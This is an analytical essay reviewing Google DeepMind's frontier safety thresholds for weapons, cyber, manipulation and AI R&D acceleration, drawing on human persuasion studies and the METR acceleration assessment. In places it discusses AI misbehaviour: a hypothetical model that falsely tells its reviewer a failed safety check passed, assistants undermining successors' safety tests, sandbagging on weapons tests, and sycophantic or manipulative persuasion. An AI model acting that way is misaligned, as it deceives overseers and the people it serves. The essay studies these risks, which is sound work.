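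The trial is still better evidence than any written test, and it suggests that in mid-2025 there was a wide gap between good advice and successful laboratory work. It can't settle the question for later models. A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and even a modest effect might matter if many people tried. The participants were also novices, but the CCL is defined by an attacker's resources, so it would cover somebody with a biology degree and little money. Google's outside testers thought it was trained people who saved time by using Gemini 3 Pro.

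### Better measurement or a moved line

Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions, most notably those about cloning, and about as well on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. So its milder verdict must come largely from the new definition and the new ways of testing.

Google presents the change as better measurement. It says that its earlier method looked mainly at a model's abilities in isolation, and that the new one looks more directly at the harm likely to follow in the real world. An invented example shows why that could matter. In the usual sense of the term, the expected harm that a model adds in one scenario is:

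(chance of a successful attack with the model − chance without it) × harm if it succeeds

Suppose a model triples the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people. If the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the model adds 10 expected deaths a year. If it rises from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, the model adds 0.1. A test of how much the model helps would give the same result in both cases, although the danger differs by a factor of a hundred. The new definition is also stricter in one respect, because it covers attackers with medium resources as well as those with low resources.

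The same example supports the suspicious reading. Nobody knows whether the starting chance is nearer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so whoever chooses the estimate largely decides the verdict. Google makes the estimates itself, out of public view. It also changed the definition soon after a model had come close enough to the old threshold to need extra safeguards, and that timing is awkward even if its motives were good.

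The change itself seems defensible, since harm is what people care about. Google could address much of the suspicion by assessing both models under both definitions and publishing the results, which wouldn't require describing the scenarios.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash

A later test suggests that Google had not moved the CCL well beyond its models' reach. In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper, faster models, crossed the alert threshold for weapons under the April 2026 framework. Google DeepMind reports that some expert testers obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the CCL because the average result was modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

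The second reason is stronger than the first. We can learn little from an average about an attacker who might be the exception, and some of the testers here succeeded completely. But those testers were experts. If the model provides certain details only to people who already know what to ask, someone without that knowledge gets much less from it. It is hard to say how much less, because a determined attacker could learn some of what to ask, perhaps from another AI model.

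Google also ruled out the lower threshold, the TCL, "with reasonable confidence", because it judged that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the most important paths to harm. This seems to conflict with the finding about the experts. The experts may have supplied the missing depth themselves, or Google may test the two thresholds against different scenarios. Either way, a model can set off the early warning for severe harm while Google rules out the threshold for lesser harm, so the three marks do not form a simple sequence.

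A month before this card came out, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no critical level had yet been reached. She added that without appropriate safeguards, Google "would not be launching" a model that was reaching one, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

### Gemini 4 and access for defenders

With Gemini 4, Google has put more weight on who gets access. Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Google launched the model first to a selected group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical weakness in software that hospitals use around the world. Attackers would want to find the same weakness, so a safeguard that simply blocked such work would hinder defenders too. Early access gives vetted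 defenders time to repair what the model finds.

Gemini 4 Argon's model card and a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), are both dated 13 October. In a longer report on Argon, Google DeepMind assesses the model's abilities against the weapons and cyber thresholds, and checks whether the model recognised the weapons tests and deliberately did badly. It separately tests how many kinds of dangerous request the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

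Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October. In the announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. It too went to cyber defenders first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, whose latest entry is dated 5 November 2026, has no card for Carbon.

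This is less troubling than the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released far more widely. Version 3.1 does not always require a full assessment before small, low-risk releases. But when Google removes the guardrails for vetted users, the release's safety depends mostly on the vetting and on how well those users protect their accounts. A criminal who took over one of those accounts could use the model's cyber abilities without stealing its weights, and security level 2+ would do little to prevent this.

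## Harmful manipulation: who is manipulated, and by whom

The third kind of misuse in Google's framework, after weapons and cyber attacks, is harmful manipulation. A model reaches this CCL if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if extra harm on a severe scale could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI, as it does for weapons. It does not name the high-stakes settings, and it calls the threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind kept the threshold's wording and its exploratory label in version 3.1.

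Google puts the threshold under misuse because it has in mind a person who uses a model against other people. A model that deceives its own overseers falls under misalignment, which has separate thresholds. The person misusing the model was easy to miss in the coverage. Axios reported that models might resist being shut down, then described models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. ZME Science wrote that models might "manipulate people as well", although it added that Google treats this as misuse. A reader could easily think both risks were about an AI that tricks people in order to stay switched on.

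### A propagandist, a flatterer and a misled engineer

Suppose a propagandist sets up a chatbot that poses as a neutral guide to an election and steers voters towards one candidate. The threshold fits this case well, because a person wants the change and the model brings it about in conversation. If the propagandist instead has the model write ten thousand social media posts, this is still misuse, but the threshold covers only changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and the people who read the posts never talk to it. Google's threat model for manipulation draws on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which did include text that one person uses word for word to persuade another.

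A flattering model is harder to classify. It might praise a user's bad business plan because its training rewarded answers that people liked. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) among the ways a model can win trust, which makes people more receptive to both honest argument and manipulation. Checking users' identities or closing abusive accounts would not help here, because nobody is misusing the model and the user is the victim.

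No threshold in the framework fits flattery well. Flattery could count as misalignment in the loose sense used by Shah and colleagues, which includes biases from training, but the framework's misalignment thresholds are about losing control of a model, and flattering a customer does not threaten that control. A model skilled enough at flattery could still reach the manipulation CCL, which depends on what a model can do and not on who wants it done, but the rules would then direct Google to guard against malicious users.

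In the third case, a model pursuing an aim of its own tells the engineer who reviews its work that a failed safety check has passed. No person wants the deception, so this is misalignment. If an employee had told the model to lie, the same false report would be misuse. The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Closing an account can stop a propagandist, but if the model is the source of the deception, the developer has to monitor the model.

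Still, a model that could change the minds of millions of voters would presumably also be good at persuading a reviewer. Google's manipulation tests provide little evidence about this, because the participants are members of the public with no reason to suspect the chatbot, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for faults.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour may be manipulating the friend without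 saying anything false.

The paper concedes that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. It gives the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Even true statements can be manipulative if the speaker leaves out everything on the other side, and the paper lists such cherry-picking as a persuasive mechanism.

Manipulation can do harm in two ways. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which bypasses or weakens a person's judgement whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, for example when someone follows sound diet advice and then develops an eating disorder.

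Google's threshold counts only outcomes. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains this briefly, saying that the framework is about capabilities. This is presumably because a capability threshold concerns what a model could bring about, whereas process harm depends on how the model behaves. And an attempt to make one user feel guilty is far from severe harm. Counting outcomes can also catch a propagandist who changes minds on a large scale with accurate but one-sided facts, whom a count of manipulative tricks might miss.

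But the threshold leaves out a model that slightly weakens many people's judgement without changing any particular belief enough to measure. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to pay more attention to the process of persuasion. They argued that people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are harmful. Advice to count calories, for instance, may help one user and hurt another who is already underweight. They also thought that developers could change a model's behaviour more easily than its distant effects, and they expected manipulation to make bad outcomes more likely, so that reducing manipulation would also reduce harmful outcomes. Google has since collected some evidence on whether manipulative tactics are what changes people's minds.

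### The study behind the Gemini 3 Pro verdict

When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a company representative mentioned new tests, including studies with human participants. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, with the option of using a set of manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their opinion before and after. To measure behaviour, Google recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

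Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, let alone the CCL. Google does not say in its account of the test where that threshold lies, so readers cannot tell how wide the margin was.

A study of this size could also miss a real improvement. As a rough guide, suppose half the people who talk to the older model change their minds. With 421 people talking to each model, a study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, but would probably miss a difference of five. The result is therefore good evidence against a large increase in persuasiveness between the two models, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

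Google also counted how often the models used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, in the conversations with participants and in simulated ones where a second chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used such cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that this made it more effective. Because the threshold concerns outcomes, Google based its verdict mainly on the human study.

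Yet the increase also appeared in simulated conversations where the model's only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. This is the closest the report comes to evidence about a model that manipulates people unprompted, and the change was for the worse. Google said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further safeguards.

Outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This result is reassuring about crude propaganda, but less so about a chatbot that persuades people politely.

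### Ten thousand more participants

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The conversations were about public policy, investment or health.

About a third of the participants read flashcards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot that had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave the other version the same kind of goal without those tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

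The researchers then gave participants a chance to act on their views. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a small extra bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could speak to a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

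The table shows where the chatbots differed significantly from the flashcards.

| Measure | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | Both chatbots did better | Both did better, especially the one told to manipulate | The one not told to manipulate did worse |
| Switched sides | Both did better | Both did better | Only the one told to manipulate did better |
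| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or staked money | No clear difference | Both did better | No clear difference |

These results make the earlier verdict on Gemini 3 Pro look narrower. That verdict was based on participants in one country, and the later experiments found differences between countries on every measure. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in nearly every comparison. The petitions and donations in the earlier study also match the later policy task, but the chatbots were most effective on finance. A model could therefore stay well below an alert threshold based on British opinions about policy and still be considerably better at influencing what people do with their savings.

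The choice of flashcards also affects the comparison. Akbulut and colleagues found that the health flashcards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. This may partly explain why the chatbots did so poorly on health. Participants also rated the model more repetitive and less engaging on that subject, possibly because of its built-in caution about medical subjects. Since the result depends partly on the flashcards used, outperforming them is a rather unstable standard for a safety threshold.

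In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to manipulate used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies, against 8.8 per cent for the other chatbot. Yet the two were about equally good at changing minds on policy, and often on the other subjects. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position, while those whose chatbot disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the world around them were more likely to. These findings about particular cues are only correlations and were not corrected for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

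This is evidence against the idea that developers could reduce harmful outcomes simply by reducing manipulative tactics. If a chatbot is nearly as effective with a third of the tactics, ordinary argument probably accounts for most of its effect. Akbulut and colleagues describe other research that supports this explanation. In large experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information it offered, and that tailoring messages to the individual added little. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. An earlier study by Matz and colleagues did find a clear benefit from tailoring, so that question remains open.

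But if facts account for most of a chatbot's influence, Google's test mainly measures persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", since it counts any change of mind, however the chatbot brought it about. The Gemini 3 Pro report had called it "manipulative efficacy". The broader measure is defensible for a threshold based on outcomes, because a propagandist can do damage with honest techniques. But a high score isn't necessarily a bad sign. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

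### From a changed mind to severe harm

Google's human studies measure what happens to one person after one conversation. Harm on a severe scale also depends on how many people a manipulator reaches, how long the effect lasts and what people do as a result. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of one in every fifty people who talk to it. If 20,000 voters use it, it changes 400 votes. If five million use it, it changes 100,000, which could decide a close national election. If half of those people return to their old view before polling day, the figure drops to 50,000. Google's experiments can help estimate the share of people who change their vote, although they measured petitions and small sums of money, not votes. They cannot be used to estimate how many people would use the chatbot or how many would return to their old view before polling day.

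Participants gave their final answers straight after the conversation, so how long the effects last is unknown. A paper from outside Google, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), tested manipulative conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,035 people. A smaller replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost the same average shift in belief, just under 16 points, which suggests that this ability is not peculiar to one company's model. But this experiment did not follow people up either, so nobody knows whether they had changed their minds or were going along with the chatbot for the moment.

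Researchers cannot ethically try to ruin people's finances or health to test whether a model can. Akbulut and colleagues instead used small stakes as an indicator, reasoning that minor harm to many individuals can add up to serious harm to a society. Real stakes might make people more careful, but a trusted companion chatbot might influence them far more than an unfamiliar one in a paid experiment. The study also left out voice, video, and the use of models to write material for other kinds of influence campaigns.

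King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presents the work as the first validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it. The warning seems to describe the work more accurately than the "real world" claim does. The toolkit is useful for comparing one model with the next, and Google has published the materials so that others can repeat the studies. King says the company plans to study audio, video and AI agents, and is exploring how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

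With so little known about the scale of the harm, Google recommends the same fairly modest security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyber attacks. This is because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm in its other scenarios, and thinks society can defend itself against manipulation on a large scale. It also thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

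The first reason is sound but incomplete. A false belief takes time to spread, and platforms, journalists and rival campaigns can respond. But slow harm can be hard to notice, and social defences work only if enough people realise they are being manipulated. The choice of level is also a little awkward, because governments are among the most likely propagandists and level 2+ is not meant to keep out a determined state. But a state that can get similar results from a freely available model has little reason to steal Google's.

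### OpenAI's opposite choice

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, along with cyber attacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), five months before Google added its manipulation threshold.

Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

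OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The definition of severe harm may be part of the reason, since a stolen election could do enormous damage without killing thousands of people or causing a financial loss that anyone could calculate. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

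Goldman and Kahn found experts divided. One safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle propaganda through terms of service, because persuasion is a much vaguer risk than help with a weapon and harder to test before release. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion can be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive.

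The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the criteria in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He suspected that persuasion had failed the last criterion because people can in principle correct a false belief after it has spread. He accepted that a company may reasonably leave out harms that society can repair as they appear. But a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people that there was nothing to repair, and even that it was not especially persuasive, so a harm that seemed reversible might never be reversed.

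This objection also applies to Google's faith in social defences. The objection's strength depends on how persuasive models become. Neither of Google's studies shows anything close to an AI that can convince people of anything, and on health one of its chatbots did worse than flashcards. At that level, OpenAI's reliance on society's ability to correct mistakes is reasonable. But Mowshowitz is right that a company should look for the danger before it arrives, and even Google's imperfect test is better than none. The test would probably detect a large jump in persuasiveness before release, while OpenAI can investigate misuse only once people are using the model. OpenAI's investigations do, however, cover campaigns in which the model writes the propaganda and people spread it, which Google's threshold leaves out.

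## AI that does AI research, and whether people can still follow it

A model that is good at building better AI might speed up progress so much that laws, safety tests and human checking fall behind. Unlike misuse, harm from ML R&D does not require a malicious user.

### Acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind sets two CCLs for ML R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Because the definition says "any team", a model that could replace one team but not the others would presumably fall short.

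A model could reach the acceleration level without reaching the automation level. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing and correcting code. A model that makes the coding five times as fast cuts those 40 days to 8 and the whole project to 68, so a team can finish almost one and a half times as many projects a year. If every team gained that much, AI progress might well speed up substantially. But people would still choose the questions, design the experiments and interpret the results, so the model would not have automated any team's work.

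Conversely, a model might do everything a research team does at the same price, but progress would be no faster if the company still lacked the computing power to run all the experiments it wanted. Google expects the two abilities to appear together, but it set separate levels because either one might increase some of the risks by itself.

The acceleration level is an odd fit for a system of capability thresholds because it describes something that has already happened. Most of the other levels describe what a model could do, which testers can try to check before release. Nobody can confirm the acceleration level for a new model, and even for an older one it takes a series of results to tell a faster trend from a few lucky results.

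The wording also makes Google's rule on internal use slightly circular. Google requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model at this level, but large-scale internal use is the most likely way for a model to reach it. Read literally, the rule would first apply to a model that employees were already using widely. Version 3.0 partly avoids this because its test is whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, so Google can act on a forecast. Version 3.1 drops that phrase but keeps the alert thresholds, which serve much the same purpose.

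### Four routes to harm

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind names four main threat models for ML R&D, which have little in common except that they all depend on the same AI ability.

The first risk Google describes is that more people could gain access to dangerous AI. Few people have the expertise to build a powerful model, but a malicious group would not need them if it had a model that could do their work. If the group stole the model's weights and rented computing power, it might train the model further in hacking or weapons design. Google adds that this would create new problems for existing governance, presumably because most rules for advanced AI target a few large developers.

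A developer could also come to depend on AI systems it has no good reason to trust. If AI assistants write the code and run the experiments, a misaligned one could quietly undermine the work, including the safety tests of its successor. As the company hands over more of the work, fewer of its staff know the work well enough to notice.

Google's third worry is economic and geopolitical, and it could arise even if every model does exactly what its owner wants. If one company or country automates AI research well before the others, its models help build better ones, and its lead may grow with each generation. Google mentions concentrated economic power and "destabilizing geopolitical forces" as possible results. A government that saw a rival pulling ahead might take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as cutting its own safety tests short.

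Finally, AI progress may become too fast for the institutions that oversee it. Google promises to review its framework at least once a year. If progress doubled in speed, a yearly review would have to cover what used to be two years of change, and a parliament that needs two years to pass a law would have to anticipate what used to be four.

Google considered these scenarios too abstract and novel to model numerically. That seems reasonable, because the harm from a regulator acting a year late is hard to estimate even in principle, whereas an attack with a weapon has victims to count.

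But the acceleration level has no number in it either, and the difficulty of estimating harm doesn't explain why. The speed of progress can be roughly measured, and Anthropic defines its comparable threshold as a doubling of that speed. Google's word "substantially" leaves unclear whether 1.3 times the old rate would count, and the framework doesn't specify which years the "historical rates" come from.

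### Protecting the weights and watching the office

Google notes that most of the four threat models involve people with ample resources, which helps explain why it recommends stronger security here than for weapons. A model that speeds up AI research is worth most to those who already have a lot of computing power, such as states or large companies, so they can also pay for a serious break-in.

For the acceleration level, Google recommends security level 3. It reasons that a thief could use the model to develop even more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. It doesn't go as high as level 4, because a thief would get the weights without the software, data and colleagues that make them useful.

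That comfort mostly disappears at the automation level, since a model that can do a whole team's work could presumably rebuild much of what the thief failed to steal. Google therefore recommends RAND's security level 4, and says that theft by "an actor (or AI systems)" with enough computing power could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence. The words in brackets cover a case in which no person is using the stolen model, which goes further than most of the framework. Google also admits that RAND did not design its security levels specifically for this kind of risk.

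Security alone would not be enough, because much of the danger can arise before anything leaves the company. Google warns that these abilities may encourage developers to use models more widely, which increases the risk. A model that saves researchers weeks of work will probably get more permissions than one that saves them minutes. Google's listed safeguards therefore partly address how its own staff use the model. They include limiting what the model can access, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to behave as intended.

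In version 3.1, Google DeepMind changed which internal deployments need review, from "large scale" ones to "high-risk" ones. Its examples are building internal security systems and automating ML R&D. This is probably an improvement, because three engineers who let a model rewrite the company's access controls may create more danger than 50,000 employees who use it for email. But someone at Google has to judge which uses are high-risk, which is less straightforward than counting users.

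Both versions let Google keep developing a model at either level without an approved safety case, as long as it judges the security of the weights adequate. This permission may be narrower than it looks, because using a model to help develop its successor is internal use, and version 3.1 explicitly counts that use as high-risk.

### Would people still understand the systems?

Google's concern is that society could become less able to manage AI's risks, which is different from the claim in the press that AI might build systems people cannot understand. Either problem can occur without the other. A government might understand every model perfectly and still be too slow to regulate them, and engineers routinely manage the risks of things they only partly understand.

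The press's claim follows from Google's only if several assumptions are added. AI would have to make the important design decisions itself, since people still choose the designs if a model only writes code faster. People would also have to stop checking those decisions, either because they lacked the time or because the model's results were usually good. This second assumption is fairly plausible, because companies that check less gain a competitive advantage.

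For this scenario to happen, the systems AI builds would also have to be harder to understand than the ones people build, and it is less obvious that they would be. The models doing the research might find designs that work for reasons nobody can explain, but a company could instruct them to prefer designs that people can inspect. Methods for understanding AI would also have to improve more slowly than AI itself, even though the same models could work on those methods.

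Some evidence supports this last assumption. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals on AI safety. Experienced researchers compared proposals written by a model, and the test used the 92 pairs on which their preferences were strong. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with those preferences 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and with so few pairs the model's result is only just distinguishable from that. If models are better at improving AI than at recognising good safety research, automation could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about it. But the test covers only one skill, and human preference is an uncertain guide to which research is good.

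The press claim also exaggerates how much would change. Nobody fully understands today's models, because training, not an engineer, sets their weights. But people can still follow the research, including which experiments a team ran, what it concluded and why it picked one design over another. Losing track of that would be a new problem, and the press's worry would be better stated in those terms.

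Some experts do hold something like the view that the headline wrongly attributed to Google's framework. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research to bring faster progress and an "impaired ability for humans to understand and control AI", and others who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

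### Five tasks for Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither ML R&D level. Google based this mainly on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that METR published in 2024. Each task takes a skilled engineer several hours. Google left out two tasks that need internet access.

For each of the remaining five tasks, Google DeepMind based the model's score on 16 two-hour attempts, a total of 32 hours. To make the scores depend less on luck, it ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random and took the best score from each draw. Counting only the best attempt is fair when a researcher can see which attempt worked. On one task the model had no access to its scores, so Google used the average.

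Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three tasks and scored roughly twice as high on the other two. In one of those two, the model has to make a training program run faster, and in the other it has to use small experiments to work out the best settings for a much larger training run. The combined score was still "substantially below the alert threshold", though Google gives no figure for that threshold. The two tasks with the large gains arguably most resemble the work of building a large model, so the combined score may understate the improvement.

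Google argues from these results that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, and that a model that does badly even on this part is unlikely to speed up AI research as a whole.

A low score is good evidence that a model cannot yet automate a whole research team's work, because that work includes short, well-defined tasks of this kind. A high score would be much weaker evidence that it can, because real research also involves choosing the problem, working for months without a clear score and persuading colleagues to share their computing power.

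The argument is weaker for acceleration. Because Gemini 3 Pro is below the alert threshold for automation, Google infers that it cannot substantially speed up AI progress. But a model can speed up research without automating anyone's job, as the one in the 100-day project does. A model that gets stuck when it works alone for two hours may still save an engineer half a day, since the engineer can take over where it fails. RE-Bench does not measure this help, because it tests a model working alone.

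Google may also use evidence about how fast its own research is going, but the Gemini 3 Pro report contains none. I think the verdict was probably right, since a model that scored this low on short tasks is unlikely to have transformed the longer ones. But five tasks can't rule out substantial acceleration, though they could make it look improbable.

### A year later

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If a model instantly wrote all the code for the 100-day project, the other 60 days of work would remain, so the team would be only about 1.7 times as fast. For a larger gain, AI would also have to speed up the thinking that researchers do between coding tasks.

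In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a part of that thinking that they call experimental research taste. They gave each model a fixed research problem and had it design experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that a model could not score well just by being a good programmer. The test had eight new open-ended tasks, and each run ended after 40 hours of computing time on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

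Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, at least two on each, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did best of the 20 models. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score, and the model's run cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.3 figure is 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight. The best of two or three recruited experts may also not be as good as the best researcher at a leading laboratory.

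The trend is less clear because it depends on the measure. The best models' advantage, measured by computing time saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Performance measured by final scores has kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

Both can be true if gains get harder towards the end of a task. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 20 hours of computing time and 84 after 40. A model that reaches 84 after 20 hours has halved the time needed, but may finish at only 87. The time saved matters more to a laboratory short of computing power, which can use the other 20 hours for another experiment, while the final score matters more to one that needs a result nobody has managed before. So Jaffe and Sherburn's results are evidence of faster research, but they do not clearly show that models are finding things that people could not.

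This also matters for the automation level. Opus 5.5 beat the experts at designing experiments, and did so far more cheaply than Google's cost condition requires. But the problem was chosen for it, so the test left out one of the hardest parts of a Google team's job, deciding what is worth working on.

### Has any model reached the acceleration level?

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. This is a better kind of evidence than RE-Bench because it covers the whole research process. It also fits the 100-day project, in which a large gain in one part becomes a smaller gain overall.

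METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team of outside researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

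The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and that estimate is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

On these figures, I think a model at Anthropic would meet Google's definition. People have used it to speed up AI development, and nearly doubling the pace, mostly because of AI, is substantial in the ordinary sense of the word. Cotra (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic's own threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

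The figures are not very firm, though. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Hardly anyone would call an acceleration to 1.1 times the old pace substantial, and whether 1.4 qualifies depends on what Google means by the word. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may have improved faster than on the messier problems that take up much of a researcher's time.

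*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline for the comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. Someone who took "historical rates" to mean the average since 2015, say, might get a different answer from the same recent results.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, and it is close to Google's own concern about proliferation. But the public sees the conclusion and little of the argument for it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

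RSI in Mowshowitz's title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI perhaps less than a year away, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These forecasts are harder to dismiss because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But they extend a short and uncertain trend far into the future. Such forecasts can also depend heavily on the measure used, since one of TasteVal's two measures doubles every three months while the other takes more than a year to double.

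Google's finding and METR's can both be true, because they concern different companies and measure different things. Anthropic's models may be more useful for research than Google's, or its staff may rely on them more. Google looked at whether the whole research process had sped up, whereas METR's headline estimate concerns how fast the resulting models improve. If AI helped researchers choose better projects, a company's models could improve faster even though each project still took about as long.

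Much therefore depends on the measure, and Google chooses it, applies it to itself and decides what "substantially" means. A positive finding would call for security level 3 and a safety case before high-risk internal use, just when the model had become most valuable to the people using it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Google could make its verdict much easier to check by naming a baseline period and a figure, as Anthropic has done, and by letting outsiders see how fast its research is moving.

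## Undermining human control: situational awareness and stealth

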